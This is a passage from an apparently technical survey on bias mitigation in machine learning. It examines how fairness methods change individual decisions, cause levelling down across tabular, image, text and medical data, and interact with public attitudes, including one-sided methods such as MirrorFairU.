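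## Which members of each group gain or lose

Even together, a group's selection, true positive and false positive rates show only net changes. Suppose a lender approves 30 of a group's 100 applicants before mitigation and 35 after, so the selection rate rises by 5 percentage points. The lender may have kept all 30 original borrowers and added five. Or it may have approved 20 applicants it had previously refused and refused 15 of the original 30, half of them.

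If *G* members of a group of *n* gain the favourable outcome and *L* lose it, then

$$\Delta SR=\frac{G-L}{n}\qquad\text{share of decisions changed}=\frac{G+L}{n}$$

The selection rates only loosely limit the share of people whose decision changes. In this example that share is at least 5%, but it would be 65% if the lender refused all 30 people it originally approved and approved 35 others. Changes in true positive and false positive rates are also net figures, the first among people whose true label is positive and the second among those whose true label is negative. So some members of the unprivileged group may have lost out even though FairSMOTE raised that group's average selection rate in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

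### Reordering within a group

When a lender lowers a group's cut-off score without changing anyone's score, no one in that group loses approval, and those with the highest scores below the old cut-off gain it first. But many methods retrain the model, which changes the scores, so a person can fall behind others in the same group.

Goethals, Favier and Calders measured this in *Reranking individuals*. They trained a neural network on each of five datasets, applied seven mitigation methods with default settings, and compared the order of people's scores before and after. Their measure, Kendall's tau, checks every pair of people:

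$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in reverse order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

It is 1 if the order stays the same, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if the order reverses. A value of 0.73 means that about 14% of pairs have swapped places. The table gives the results for the Adult data, where 23.9% of people actually have high incomes.

| Method | Share selected | τ, women | τ, men | Gap in selection rates | Accuracy |
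|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.7% | 1 | 1 | 0.260 | 80.6% |
| Learning fair representations | 0.5% | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 76.6% |
| Disparate impact remover | 17.4% | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.164 | 82.5% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 16.1% | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.090 | 82.0% |
| Meta fair classifier | 17.8% | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.139 | 81.0% |
| Reject-option classification | 39.3% | 1 | 1 | 0.055 | 72.8% |
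| Equalized-odds processing | 15.1% | 1 | 1 | 0.046 | 77.0% |
| Separate cut-offs | 16.7% | 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 79.3% |

Separate cut-offs for men and women reduced the gap to 0.005, and so did learning fair representations, which re-encodes the data to hide group membership. The cut-offs selected a sixth of the population and did not change how people were ranked. The re-encoding selected one person in 200, and within each sex its scores were no better than chance at picking out high earners. Its accuracy was 76.6%, barely above the 76.1% of a model that selected nobody.

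Kendall's tau does not detect changes in who is selected when the scores stay the same. Equalized-odds processing leaves the scores unchanged but reverses the decisions of randomly chosen people, so a man with a very high score can lose the favourable outcome while a man with a lower score keeps it. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) offers a stricter test, which random reversals usually fail. A rule has "within-group fairness" if every selected member of a group is more likely to be qualified than every refused member.

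Reordering the members of a group can also make their ranking more accurate. With adversarial debiasing on the Adult data, the chance that a randomly chosen high-earning woman outranks a randomly chosen low-earning woman rose from 81% to 83%. For men, it rose from 83% to 84%.

Goethals, Favier and Calders also prove that separate cut-offs can reproduce every optimal fair decision if, and only if, the biased scores put the members of each group in the right order. Suppose biased records lead a model to give every woman 90% of the score she should have. The women are still in the right order, so lowering their cut-off from 0.50 to 0.45 corrects the bias completely. Reordering makes sense when the records are also biased within a group, for example if employers underpaid mothers more than other women. A method that corrected this might look less accurate when tested on the same biased records.

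### Comparing methods that select different numbers

The methods in the table selected between 0.5% and 39.3% of people. One method may be less accurate than another because it chose worse candidates, or only because it chose more or fewer of them. An employer with a fixed number of posts could not use either extreme without adjustment. *Fairness Theatre* applies the same reasoning to universities, which cannot use a method that flags many more students than their staff can help.

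Goethals, Favier and Calders therefore propose deciding how to rank people separately from how many to select. A developer would first judge each method by how well its scores rank qualified people above unqualified ones within each group. The organisation would then set cut-offs to suit its number of places and its fairness target. If a retrained model ranks neither group better than the original did, they recommend keeping the original scores and using separate cut-offs for each group, unless there is reason to suspect bias within groups.

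A developer can't always use separate cut-offs for each group, because the law may forbid setting them by sex or race, or the organisation may not know which group an applicant belongs to. Where separate cut-offs are possible, the developer can also directly limit how many decisions change. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) describes a method that mixes cut-offs for each group to meet several fairness targets while changing as few decisions as possible on average.

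### Equal scores, different people

Two methods can have similar accuracy and similar gaps and still change the decisions of different people. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, tested this on five tabular datasets, tuning the methods where possible to reach similar scores. They propose five questions about any mitigated model:

- How many people's decisions changed?
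- How many of the changes were favourable and how many unfavourable?
- What share of each group does the model now select?
- What kinds of people did the changes affect?
- In which smaller groups, such as age bands, does a gap remain?

Three of the methods, each used to pursue demographic parity on the Adult data, had accuracies between 81.7% and 83.2%. In the main comparison, under all three methods, the sex selected less often had a selection rate at least 90% of the other's.

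| Method | Men selected | Women selected | Decisions changed, average run | Decisions changed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.9% | 8.8% | | |
| Learning fair representations | 17.4% | 17.9% | 11.7% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 14.5% | 14.1% | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| Reject-option classification | 9.3% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 11.2% |

Each method changed about the same number of decisions. Learning fair representations doubled the women's selection rate. Reject-option classification levelled down, cutting the men's selection rate by two-thirds and leaving the women's unchanged.

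Who gains can also depend on the version of a method and its settings. Reject-option classification reverses the decisions the model is least sure of. In *Reranking individuals*, it raised the share of people selected on the Adult data from 24.7% to 39.3%, but in the version that Krco and colleagues used, the share fell to about 9%. Another method, learning fair representations, selected 0.5% of people with default settings and more than 17% here.

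Krco and colleagues measured whether the methods affected the same people by dividing the number of people whose decisions every method changed by the number whose decisions at least one method changed. This overlap was below 9% on every dataset, partly because some methods changed far more decisions than others. On the credit card data, one method changed 0.4% of decisions and another changed 18.4%, so the overlap could not have exceeded about 2%. On the Adult data, the limit was about 45%, so the low overlap there shows that the methods affected different people.

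The last column of the table shows how much the outcome depends on chance in training. "All ten runs" is a demanding standard, since a decision with an 85% chance of changing in each run has only a 20% chance of changing in all ten. But exponentiated gradient reduction, which produces a partly random classifier, changed 18.9% of decisions in an average run and only 0.06% in all ten runs.

More than 37% of the changes that method made on the Adult data did nothing to close the gap, because they favoured men or disadvantaged women. The figure was 15% for learning fair representations. Krco and colleagues note that some of these changes may have been necessary to keep the model accurate.

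In their equalized odds results, separate cut-offs on the Adult data left women's true positive rate at 57% but raised their false positive rate from 2% to 5%. Almost all of the women's net gain therefore went to women recorded as low earners. Different high-earning women may also have been selected even though their true positive rate stayed the same, because some of the decisions may be random. Men's true positive rate fell from 65% to 54%.

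#### Decisions that depend on a random seed

Training often starts from a random seed, a number that fixes the computer's random choices. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained ten models with different seeds to predict students' performance, to test whether mitigation makes the seed matter more. (This is not the Long who discussed the teacher's marking.) Before mitigation, the models mostly agreed about each student. Afterwards, they still agreed about roughly half of the students, but for 20% the prediction was close to a coin flip.

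The usual measures of fairness and accuracy did not reveal this problem. On data from a Brazilian school examination, mitigation reduced the average gap in true positive and false positive rates from 0.28 to 0.04, and accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. Yet two of the methods made scores more consistent for about half of the students and much less consistent for the rest. The problem is not inevitable, since another method produced models that agreed on 90% of students.

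A fairness requirement can lead to more disagreement between models, even though it rules some models out. Long and colleagues explain this with a model that has a single cut-off. Without the requirement, one cut-off makes the fewest errors. The requirement excludes it, and two others then tie for best, one stricter and one more lenient. They have the same accuracy and the same gap between groups, but people who score between them get the favourable outcome only under the more lenient one.

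Their remedy is to average the scores of many models. Averaging 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on American school data made scores as consistent as they had been before mitigation, and the gaps stayed small. Averaging does not guarantee small gaps in general, nor does it make the decisions correct.

How much models disagree about individuals varies a good deal between applications. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studied 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons. Models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates agreed about individuals much more often than in the theoretical worst case. These models were simple scoring systems in which each feature could only raise or only lower the predicted risk, which probably left less room for disagreement. Where models do disagree, the paper suggests giving each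 prisoner the lowest of the predicted risks. No prisoner is then rated a higher risk because of which model was chosen, but more people who will reoffend are also labelled low-risk.

Decisions about some individuals can change without any retraining. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept a language model fixed and changed only the precision of its arithmetic. This altered 41 of 204,204 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another, and the two sets of people affected only partly overlapped. No verdict changed in the main fairness tests, which used unweighted data.

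### Splitting results by group and label

Overall accuracy can hide changes within groups. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) found that mitigation kept overall accuracy within 1 to 3% of its original level but changed accuracy for people with the same group and label by as much as 33%. They report accuracy separately for qualified and unqualified people in each group. Accuracy among qualified people is the true positive rate, and accuracy among unqualified people is 1 minus the false positive rate, so we can calculate both rates. The table shows them for two sets of decision trees, one on the Bank data and one on MEPS (listed earlier as Mep), using the paper's labels for the groups.

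| | TPR, privileged | TPR, unprivileged | FPR, privileged | FPR, unprivileged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, original | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Bank, reweighting | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| MEPS, original | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| MEPS, synthetic records | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

On the Bank data, reweighting was meant to help customers under 25, but the original model already gave them higher true positive and false positive rates than older customers, so the label "unprivileged" does not fit them here. Reweighting reduced their favourable outcomes and lowered their true positive rate by 10 points, more than was needed to match the older customers' rate.

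On the MEPS healthcare data, adding synthetic records lowered all four rates. The gap in true positive rates shrank from 0.06 to 0.04, but qualified people in both groups were selected less often. Each change was only a few points, so this is weaker evidence than the Bank result.

### Counting people in each direction

Splitting the results by label still gives only net changes. To show turnover, a developer has to run the original and mitigated models on the same people and count how many gained and how many lost, separately for each group and label. With two groups and two labels, this gives eight counts.

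In variant (a), the lender made 150 more loans to the unprivileged group, 60 of them to repayers. Two methods could have produced this result in different ways.

| Unprivileged group | Repayers: gained / lost | Non-repayers: gained / lost | Decisions changed | SR | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 60 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 150 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Method 2 | 120 / 60 | 130 / 40 | 350 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

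All three rates are the same, but under Method 2 a quarter of the 240 repayers who originally had loans lose them. The change in the true positive rate is the number of repayers who gain loans minus the number who lose them, divided by the total number of repayers. The same calculation for non-repayers gives the change in the false positive rate, so the counts are enough to work out both changes.

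The number of people whose decisions change after mitigation needs a benchmark, because retraining the original model with a new seed and no mitigation would also change some decisions. If the mitigated model changes decisions for 12% of people and retraining alone changes them for 3%, most of the changes come from mitigation. If retraining alone changes them for 10%, most of the changes could have happened without mitigation.

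## Experiments on images, text and medical data: cases where every group loses

In the tabular experiments, mitigation usually helped the unprivileged group, but researchers working with photographs had already found cases where it helped nobody. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested seven methods on CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The classifiers had to detect 13 features, such as eyeglasses, hats and smiles. The two groups were people whom the dataset labels male and everyone else.

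For these photographs, a group loses when the classifier becomes less accurate for it, because the people pictured gain nothing from a positive prediction such as a detected smile. For smile detection, the true positive rate is the share of smiling people whose smiles the classifier detects.

The table shows how each method changed the results, in percentage points, compared with a similar network trained without it. The figures are averages over the 13 features. "Better" and "worse" mean the groups with the higher and lower results.

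| Method | Accuracy, better | Accuracy, worse | TPR, better | TPR, worse | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting of training images | −0.3 | −0.5 | −4.9 | +2.7 | 15.2 → 7.7 |
| Domain-discriminative training | 0.0 | −0.1 | −2.2 | −2.0 | 15.2 → 15.1 |
| Domain-independent training | −0.6 | −0.6 | +3.3 | +9.0 | 15.2 → 9.6 |
| Adversarial training | −0.5 | −1.4 | −12.7 | −16.4 | 15.2 → 18.9 |
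| Debiasing with synthetic images | −0.4 | −0.3 | −3.5 | −0.1 | 12.5 → 9.1 |
| Penalty on the TPR gap | 0.0 | −2.3 | −17.8 | −9.0 | 12.5 → 3.8 |
| FairMixup | −3.4 | −5.1 | −33.0 | −28.7 | 8.0 → 3.6 |

All seven methods lowered accuracy for the worse-served group, though some of the drops were tiny. Five lowered both groups' true positive rates. FairMixup, which trains the model on blends of images from the two groups, more than halved the gap between those rates, but the classifier missed over half the features it should have detected in each group.

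Zietlow and colleagues write that the better-served group loses more. Its true positive rate did fall more under four of the five methods that lowered both groups' rates, but the worse-served group lost more accuracy under five of the seven methods. Weighting raised one group's true positive rate and lowered the other's, while domain-independent training raised both groups' rates but slightly reduced accuracy.

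### Why fairness in training may not carry over

Zietlow and colleagues explain these losses by dividing each group's error into three parts. Noise (*N*) comes from cases where the correct label is itself uncertain. Bias (*B*) is the error that remains because the model cannot fit the pattern. Variance (*V*) is the extra error that comes from having learned from one limited sample. The gap in error between groups A and B is then

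$$\left|(N_A+B_A+V_A)-(N_B+B_B+V_B)\right|$$

For a simple model on tabular data, noise and bias make up most of the error. Both appear in the training data, so a constraint that balances errors on the training data will mostly balance them on new cases too.

A large image network can fit its training data almost perfectly, which makes the bias close to zero. Most image datasets give only one label per picture, so they contain no disagreement to count as noise. The gap between groups is then roughly the difference in variance, which appears only on new images. On the training images, both groups have a true positive rate of nearly 1, so there is almost no difference for an equal-rates rule to correct.

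The gaps on new images shrank anyway, probably because the methods damaged the models. A classifier that guesses at random has the same true positive rate for every group, so making a classifier worse overall tends to narrow the gaps. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that penalties may add noise to training and that synthetic images may be unsuitable, but they did not establish which kind of damage occurred. Their argument does not cover demographic parity, which still affects training because even a perfect classifier violates it when base rates differ.

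If variance is the problem, more varied training images should help. Zietlow and colleagues generated such images with a new method, and accuracy rose by 0.1 points in the better-served group and 0.2 points in the other. But the true positive rates fell by 0.5 and 3.0 points respectively, so the result only partly supports the variance explanation.

#### Comparison with a coin toss

Ferrante and Echeveste (2024), in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, ask whether a mitigation method does better than a trivial one that replaces some predictions with coin tosses. If a share *f* of predictions is random, a true positive rate of *r* becomes

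$$(1-f)\,r+\frac{f}{2}$$

and the gap between groups shrinks to 1 − *f* of its original size.

We can apply this test to the penalty in the table, which reduced the gap to 3.8 points and left true positive rates of 56% and 52%. Tossing a coin for 70% of the predictions would produce the same gap with slightly higher rates, 57% and 53%. But accuracy would drop to about 63%, compared with 91% for the penalised model. Judging the method requires both measures, because accuracy alone would hide how many features it missed.

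### Text, and groups defined by several attributes

*Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) studied groups defined by up to four attributes at once, such as age, race, gender and country. It used face images from CelebA, tweets labelled as hate speech or not, and written answers from which a model predicts a person's anxiety or skill with numbers. It compared four fairness methods with an ordinary model and reported the rates for the best-served and worst-served groups.

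The results of this study are more mixed than Chen and colleagues suggest when they cite it as evidence that mitigation harms the best-served group without helping the worst-served one. The table sorts 32 comparisons (four methods, four tasks and two rates) by how each group's average rate changed. A lower false positive rate counts as an improvement here, because a false positive is simply an error, such as flagging a harmless tweet.

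| | Worst-served improved | Worst-served unchanged | Worst-served declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-served improved | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Best-served unchanged | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Best-served declined | 4 | 1 | 10 |

The worst-served group improved in 17 of the 32 comparisons. In 11 others, the best-served group lost and the worst-served group did not gain. In eight of those 11, the ratio between the two groups' results also grew, so the method did not make the model more equal. Only the other three count as levelling down in the strict sense.

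Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between the five training runs. The best-served group may also differ between models. Maheshwari and colleagues report levelling down more often because they count it whenever either group does worse than under the ordinary model, even if the worst-served group does better.

When Maheshwari and colleagues used one attribute on CelebA, every method improved the result for the worst-served group, by up to 0.26. With four attributes, only adversarial training improved it, by 0.03. Each added attribute divides the training data into smaller groups, which leaves fewer examples of each group to learn from.

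They also propose a fairness score meant to expose levelling down. If *e* is a group's error rate, the score is

$$\alpha\,e_{\text{worst}}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{e_{\text{best}}}{e_{\text{worst}}}$$

with lower values counted as fairer. The weight α sets how much the worst-served group's own error matters, and the suggested default is 0.5. But the ratio on the right is largest when the errors are equal, so this part of the score penalises equality. At the default weight, two groups with error rates of 0.10 and 0.50 score 0.35, while two groups that both have an error rate of 0.30 score 0.65.

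#### Side effects in language models

Mitigation can also do harm outside the attribute it targets. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four techniques to ten small open language models of one to seven billion parameters. Each experiment targeted stereotypes about race, gender, religion or profession, and the researchers then tested the model on all four.

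The test presents a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" with three possible continuations. One is stereotypical, one contradicts the stereotype and one is irrelevant. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of cases where the model finds the stereotypical continuation more likely than the contradicting one, so 50 means no preference. The language score (LMS) is the percentage where it prefers at least one of these two to the irrelevant continuation. The combined score is

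$$LMS\times\frac{\min(SS,\,100-SS)}{50}$$

A model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 90 × 40/50 = 72.

The combined score for the targeted attribute improved significantly in only 20.6% of the 160 experiments. The score for untargeted attributes worsened significantly in 31.5% of the 480 tests. Attempts to reduce stereotypes about professions lowered the combined score for professions by an average of 3.16 points. The results for religion are less reliable because they come from only 78 examples.

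These scores cover whole attributes, so they do not show which groups gained or lost. The score for race could improve even if stereotypes about one group decreased while those about another increased. The combined score can also fall because the model's language has become less coherent, which would affect all users.

### Medical predictions

In medicine, a lower true positive rate can mean undetected disease. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a system that predicts who will develop lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers start by changing the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". The system then catches more cancers but also sends more healthy people for scans. The developers stop changing predictions when they decide that further false alarms would be unacceptable.

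Suppose the system now catches 80% of future lung cancers in Black patients and 90% in white patients. The developers can still equalise the rates by relabelling some white patients as low risk until the system catches only 80% of their cancers too. Of every 100 white patients who will develop lung cancer, ten more then go without follow-up, and no Black patient benefits.

Few doctors would choose this, but an algorithm that maximises accuracy subject to equal rates may well produce it. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that, as in the lender's exchange, reversing the least certain predictions in both groups reduces accuracy the least. Accuracy also weights a missed cancer and an unnecessary scan equally, although the missed cancer does far more harm.

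Black patients in this example are still better off than they were at the start. Mittelstadt and colleagues find the results on photographs more worrying because the disadvantaged group may not gain at all. They attribute those results to developers not checking error rates on data kept out of training.

#### Hospital records

Experiments on hospital records also showed losses in almost every group. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) trained neural networks on three American databases, the largest with about 8 million patients, to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. They penalised differences between groups' scores, using ten penalty strengths for each of 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute.

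They judged each model partly by its AUROC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that a patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than one who doesn't. When the penalty targeted equal opportunity or equalized odds, strengthening it worsened predictions for all groups, with few exceptions.

Penalties for demographic parity had more varied effects. In predictions of readmission to Stanford's hospitals, one such penalty raised the AUROC for Black patients from 0.66, the lowest of any racial or ethnic group, to 0.69. Mitigation is meant to bring this kind of improvement.

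Some of the losses follow from the mathematics of equalized odds. Pfohl and colleagues required it at every cut-off, so all groups must have the same ROC curve, and predictions have to get worse for the groups that had better ones. This does not explain why the groups with the poorest predictions also lost. Pfohl and colleagues note that their penalties may cause larger losses than methods that impose fairness as a direct constraint. A strong equal opportunity penalty for sex even increased the measured violation it was meant to reduce, from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

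AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, not how many the hospital selects. A hospital could offer follow-up care to more patients from a disadvantaged group even if the AUROC fell for every group, so these results don't directly contradict the rises in selection rates that Chen and colleagues found.

True positive rates can mislead in medicine too. Ferrante and Echeveste point out that people with poor access to healthcare often see a doctor later, when the disease is more advanced and easier to detect. A model may then have a high true positive rate for that group without being good at finding early disease. They also warn that methods which hide group membership from a model can remove information it needs, for example when a disease is more common in one group. In 2024, they considered levelling down in medical imaging an unsolved problem.

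### Does the type of data decide who loses?

Chen and colleagues suggest that mitigation works differently on tabular data because the models do not fit their training data perfectly. Training error averaged 9% in their experiments. The counts of significant changes in selection rate also show that the groups' rates moved in the same directions on the training data as on new data.

| Change in selection rate | Training data | New data |
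|---|---|---|
| Privileged group: rose / fell | 22 / 144 | 19 / 133 |
| Unprivileged group: rose / fell | 169 / 12 | 164 / 8 |

These results are consistent with the explanation but do not test it, because Chen and colleagues did not compare models with high and low training error while keeping everything else the same. An average training error of 9% could include some models that fit the training data almost perfectly. If those models produced the same exchange between groups, that would be evidence against the explanation.

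The studies could instead disagree because they measure different things, since the photograph study looked mainly at accuracy and Chen and colleagues looked at favourable outcomes. But when we convert the average changes in true positive and false positive rates for seven of the tabular methods into changes in balanced accuracy, only equalized-odds processing clearly lowered it in both groups. Adversarial debiasing, for example, lowered it by about 2.5 points in the privileged group and raised it by about 1.9 points in the other. The choice of measure therefore explains only part of the disagreement.

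The hospital records are strong evidence that the disadvantaged group does not always gain when the data are tabular. But these tables are unusual, with up to 539,823 features per patient, and a neural network might memorise them much as it memorises photographs. Memorisation fits less well with two other details. Patients with similar records can have different outcomes, so some noise remains, and Pfohl and colleagues used patients outside the training set to decide when to stop training.

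In the results with one attribute on CelebA, by contrast, bias mitigation did help the group that an image classifier served worst. Maheshwari and colleagues kept the image-processing network fixed and trained only a small network on its output, which left less room to memorise the photographs. This fits the idea that a model's capacity matters more than its type of data. However, they also predicted only one feature, smiling, instead of averaging over 13, and tuned the settings to favour the worst-served group.

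Researchers could test this explanation directly by applying one mitigation method to networks of increasing size, all trained on the same tabular dataset, and recording each group's rates on the training data and on new data. If the explanation is right, the unprivileged group's gains on new data should disappear as training error approaches zero.

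## Attempts to raise one group without lowering the other

In the tabular experiments, the privileged group's selection rate fell in about half the results. Chen and colleagues worry that such losses will make people resist fairer classifiers, and they cite psychological research on how advantaged groups see equality. They therefore tried a method that changes decisions only for the unprivileged group. Other researchers propose guaranteeing every group a minimum rate or giving priority to the worst-off group.

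### How people see another group's gain

In *Whites See Racism as a Zero-Sum Game That They Are Now Losing*, Norton and Sommers (2011) asked Black and white Americans how much bias each group had faced in each decade from the 1950s to the 2000s. White respondents thought bias against white people had grown as bias against Black people declined, and had become the bigger problem by the 2000s. Black respondents' answers showed no such link. Nearly a decade later, *White (but Not Black) Americans Continue to See Racism as a Zero-Sum Game* found the same pattern among white liberals, moderates and conservatives, but only conservatives thought white people were losing.

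These surveys don't show whether people misjudge particular policies, because nobody can say exactly how much bias there was in 1970. Brown, Jacoby-Senghor and Raymundo (2022), in *If you rise, I fall*, used proposals whose descriptions included the effect on the advantaged group. They ran nine studies with more than 4,000 participants. In one, 594 white Americans read proposals such as a plan by banks to lend Latino homebuyers $7.3 billion more without changing how much they lend white homebuyers. Participants rated the effect on their own group's chances from −3 (greatly harm) to +3 (greatly improve).

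| What the proposal would do | Average rating of the effect on one's own group |
|---|---|
| Give the other group more and leave one's own unchanged | −0.50 |
| Give the other group less and leave one's own unchanged | +0.47 |
| Give the other group more, with enough for everyone in one's own group who wants it | −0.12 |
| Give the other group more, so that some people in one's own group miss out | −1.06 |
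| Give both groups more, and the other group most of it | −1.00 |
| Give both groups less, and take most from the other group | +0.71 |

The last two rows come from an experiment with invented teams, in which 496 people learned that their team received 126 bonuses and the other team 79. One plan added 5 bonuses for their team and 50 for the other, and another removed the same numbers. Each participant voted on one plan, and the votes decided how many bonuses the researchers paid. The plan that would have made participants better off won 46% of the vote and the plan that would have made them worse off won 42%, but the difference was not significant.

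Brown and colleagues also surveyed 821 white and Asian voters in California before a 2020 vote on whether to allow affirmative action in public jobs and universities. Voters who expected the measure to harm their group were more likely to oppose it, and this expectation predicted their vote better than their political orientation did. The researchers do not call the expectation a mistake here, because the measure's real effect was uncertain.

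This research only partly supports Chen and colleagues, who cite it as a reason to avoid taking anything from the privileged group. Ratings were much worse when some members of the advantaged group really would miss out (−1.06) than when nobody would (−0.12), so avoiding a loss should help. But participants often saw a loss where there was none, so a developer who leaves the privileged group's outcomes alone may still face objections.

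How the developer presents the change may also matter. In another experiment with teams, 66% of participants voted to give the other team 50 more bonuses without taking any from their own. When participants also saw an alternative that reached equality by taking 50 bonuses from their own team, support for the first plan rose to 87%. Their view of how much the first plan would harm them did not change significantly.

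#### Reactions to algorithms

In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked people about classifiers, which neither Norton and Sommers nor Brown and colleagues had done. They ran two experiments with 1,193 people in the United States, one about a system that recommends job applicants for interviews and the other about a system that recommends defendants for release on bail. Some participants read that the system was equally likely to recommend similar people from any group. Others read that, among otherwise similar people, it favoured those from historically marginalised groups or those from historically privileged ones.

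Participants in both experiments preferred the system that favoured nobody. In the hiring experiment, they rated favouring marginalised groups above favouring privileged ones, and liberals rated it as highly as favouring nobody. In the bail experiment, participants overall rated both kinds of favouritism similarly poorly, although participants of colour rated favouring marginalised groups higher than white participants did.

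The number of interviews is limited, so favouring one applicant can deny another an interview, whereas releasing one defendant doesn't keep another in jail. If people mainly disliked the loss to others, they should have minded favouritism less in the bail experiment. They did not, which suggests that many people object to unequal treatment even when nobody loses by it. The comparison is imperfect, because different people took part in each experiment and bail decisions also raise fears about crime. Lima and colleagues also never told participants that the privileged group would keep everything it had, so they did not test one-sided mitigation directly.

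Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 people in the United States about automated decisions in insurance, hiring, sentencing and mortgages. Some of them chose from a range of systems, from one that strongly favoured one group but was otherwise correct to one that favoured no group but was highly inaccurate. Preferences depended heavily on the setting, and many participants considered an unfair result a kind of inaccuracy. Every option had a drawback, so the survey doesn't show how people would react to a system that helped one group without lowering the other's rates.

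### Changing decisions for one group only

Chen and colleagues built their one-sided method, MirrorFairU, from MirrorFair, one of the eight methods in their main experiments. It has three steps:

1. Train the original model and get its decision for each person.
2. Apply MirrorFair and get its decision for each person.
3. Use the original decision for members of the privileged group and MirrorFair's decision for members of the unprivileged group.

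Suppose the original model selects 60% of the privileged group and 30% of the unprivileged group, and MirrorFair selects 45% of each. MirrorFairU then selects 60% of the privileged group and 45% of the unprivileged group.

Chen and colleagues also tested a simpler and more ambitious method, NaiveBase, which aims for equal selection rates without lowering the privileged group's rate, as in variant (c). It trains a model on 80% of the training data and measures the share of the privileged group that the model selects in the other 20%. It then finds the cut-off score that would select the same share of the unprivileged group and applies it to that group's new cases. The privileged group keeps the model's original decisions.

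The table compares both methods with ordinary MirrorFair on the 32 tasks with one attribute. A win is a significantly better result than MirrorFair's and a loss is a significantly worse one. For false positive rates and the gap measures, lower counts as better.

| | MirrorFairU: win / loss / tie | NaiveBase: win / loss / tie |
|---|---|---|
| SR, privileged | 19 / 1 / 12 | 19 / 1 / 12 |
| SR, unprivileged | 1 / 0 / 31 | 24 / 2 / 6 |
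| TPR, privileged | 16 / 1 / 15 | 17 / 1 / 14 |
| TPR, unprivileged | 1 / 0 / 31 | 22 / 1 / 9 |
| FPR, privileged | 0 / 18 / 14 | 0 / 19 / 13 |
| FPR, unprivileged | 0 / 1 / 31 | 1 / 24 / 7 |
| SPD | 1 / 16 / 15 | 19 / 4 / 9 |
| EOD | 2 / 7 / 23 | 1 / 21 / 10 |
| AOD | 1 / 12 / 19 | 2 / 18 / 12 |
| Accuracy | 2 / 2 / 28 | 0 / 24 / 8 |
| Precision | 0 / 6 / 26 | 1 / 18 / 13 |
| F1 score | 7 / 3 / 22 | 7 / 16 / 9 |

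MirrorFairU gave the privileged group a higher selection rate than MirrorFair did in 19 tasks. Both use the same method to make decisions for the unprivileged group, and as expected, that group's results were the same with one exception, which Chen and colleagues attribute to randomness in training. Accuracy rarely differed, but MirrorFairU's precision was worse in six tasks and better in none.

NaiveBase gave the unprivileged group a higher selection rate in 24 tasks, but it was less accurate in 24 and more accurate in none, so Chen and colleagues dropped it as impractical. It narrowed the gap in selection rates more often than MirrorFair did, yet it had a larger gap in true positive rates in 21 tasks. The likely cause is the reversal in variant (c), where equal selection rates gave qualified members of the unprivileged group a better chance of approval than qualified members of the privileged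 group.

An organisation might still prefer something like NaiveBase if it believes its records wrongly list many members of the unprivileged group as unqualified. Some of the measured loss in accuracy would then come from errors in the records rather than from bad decisions.

#### Whether it is a Pareto improvement

Chen and colleagues describe MirrorFairU as a Pareto improvement, but the table compares it only with MirrorFair, not with the original, unmitigated model. MirrorFairU leaves the privileged group's outcomes unchanged from the original model by construction, so the claim depends on whether the unprivileged group ever does worse.

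In at least one task, MirrorFairU probably lowered the selection rate of the unprivileged group, which it was meant to help, without raising the other group's rate. MirrorFair raised the unprivileged group's selection rate in 28 of the 32 tasks but lowered it in two, and MirrorFairU's rate for that group differed significantly from MirrorFair's in only one task. A developer can guard against such a loss by testing the method on held-out data and keeping the original model if the unprivileged group's rates fall.

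MirrorFair may also refuse some members of the unprivileged group whom the original model approved. To prevent this, a developer could approve everyone in the unprivileged group whom either model approves. That would increase the number of people selected, and probably the number selected by mistake.

The claim also depends on whether false positives count as a benefit or a harm. Chen and colleagues treat them as a possible benefit in their text, but in their results table they count the privileged group's higher false positive rate under MirrorFairU as a loss in 18 tasks. If false positives are harmful, the unprivileged group is also worse off in one respect, because MirrorFair raised its false positive rate in 27 of the 32 tasks. So MirrorFairU can be a Pareto improvement in selections but not in welfare, for instance if the extra selections are loans that people cannot repay.

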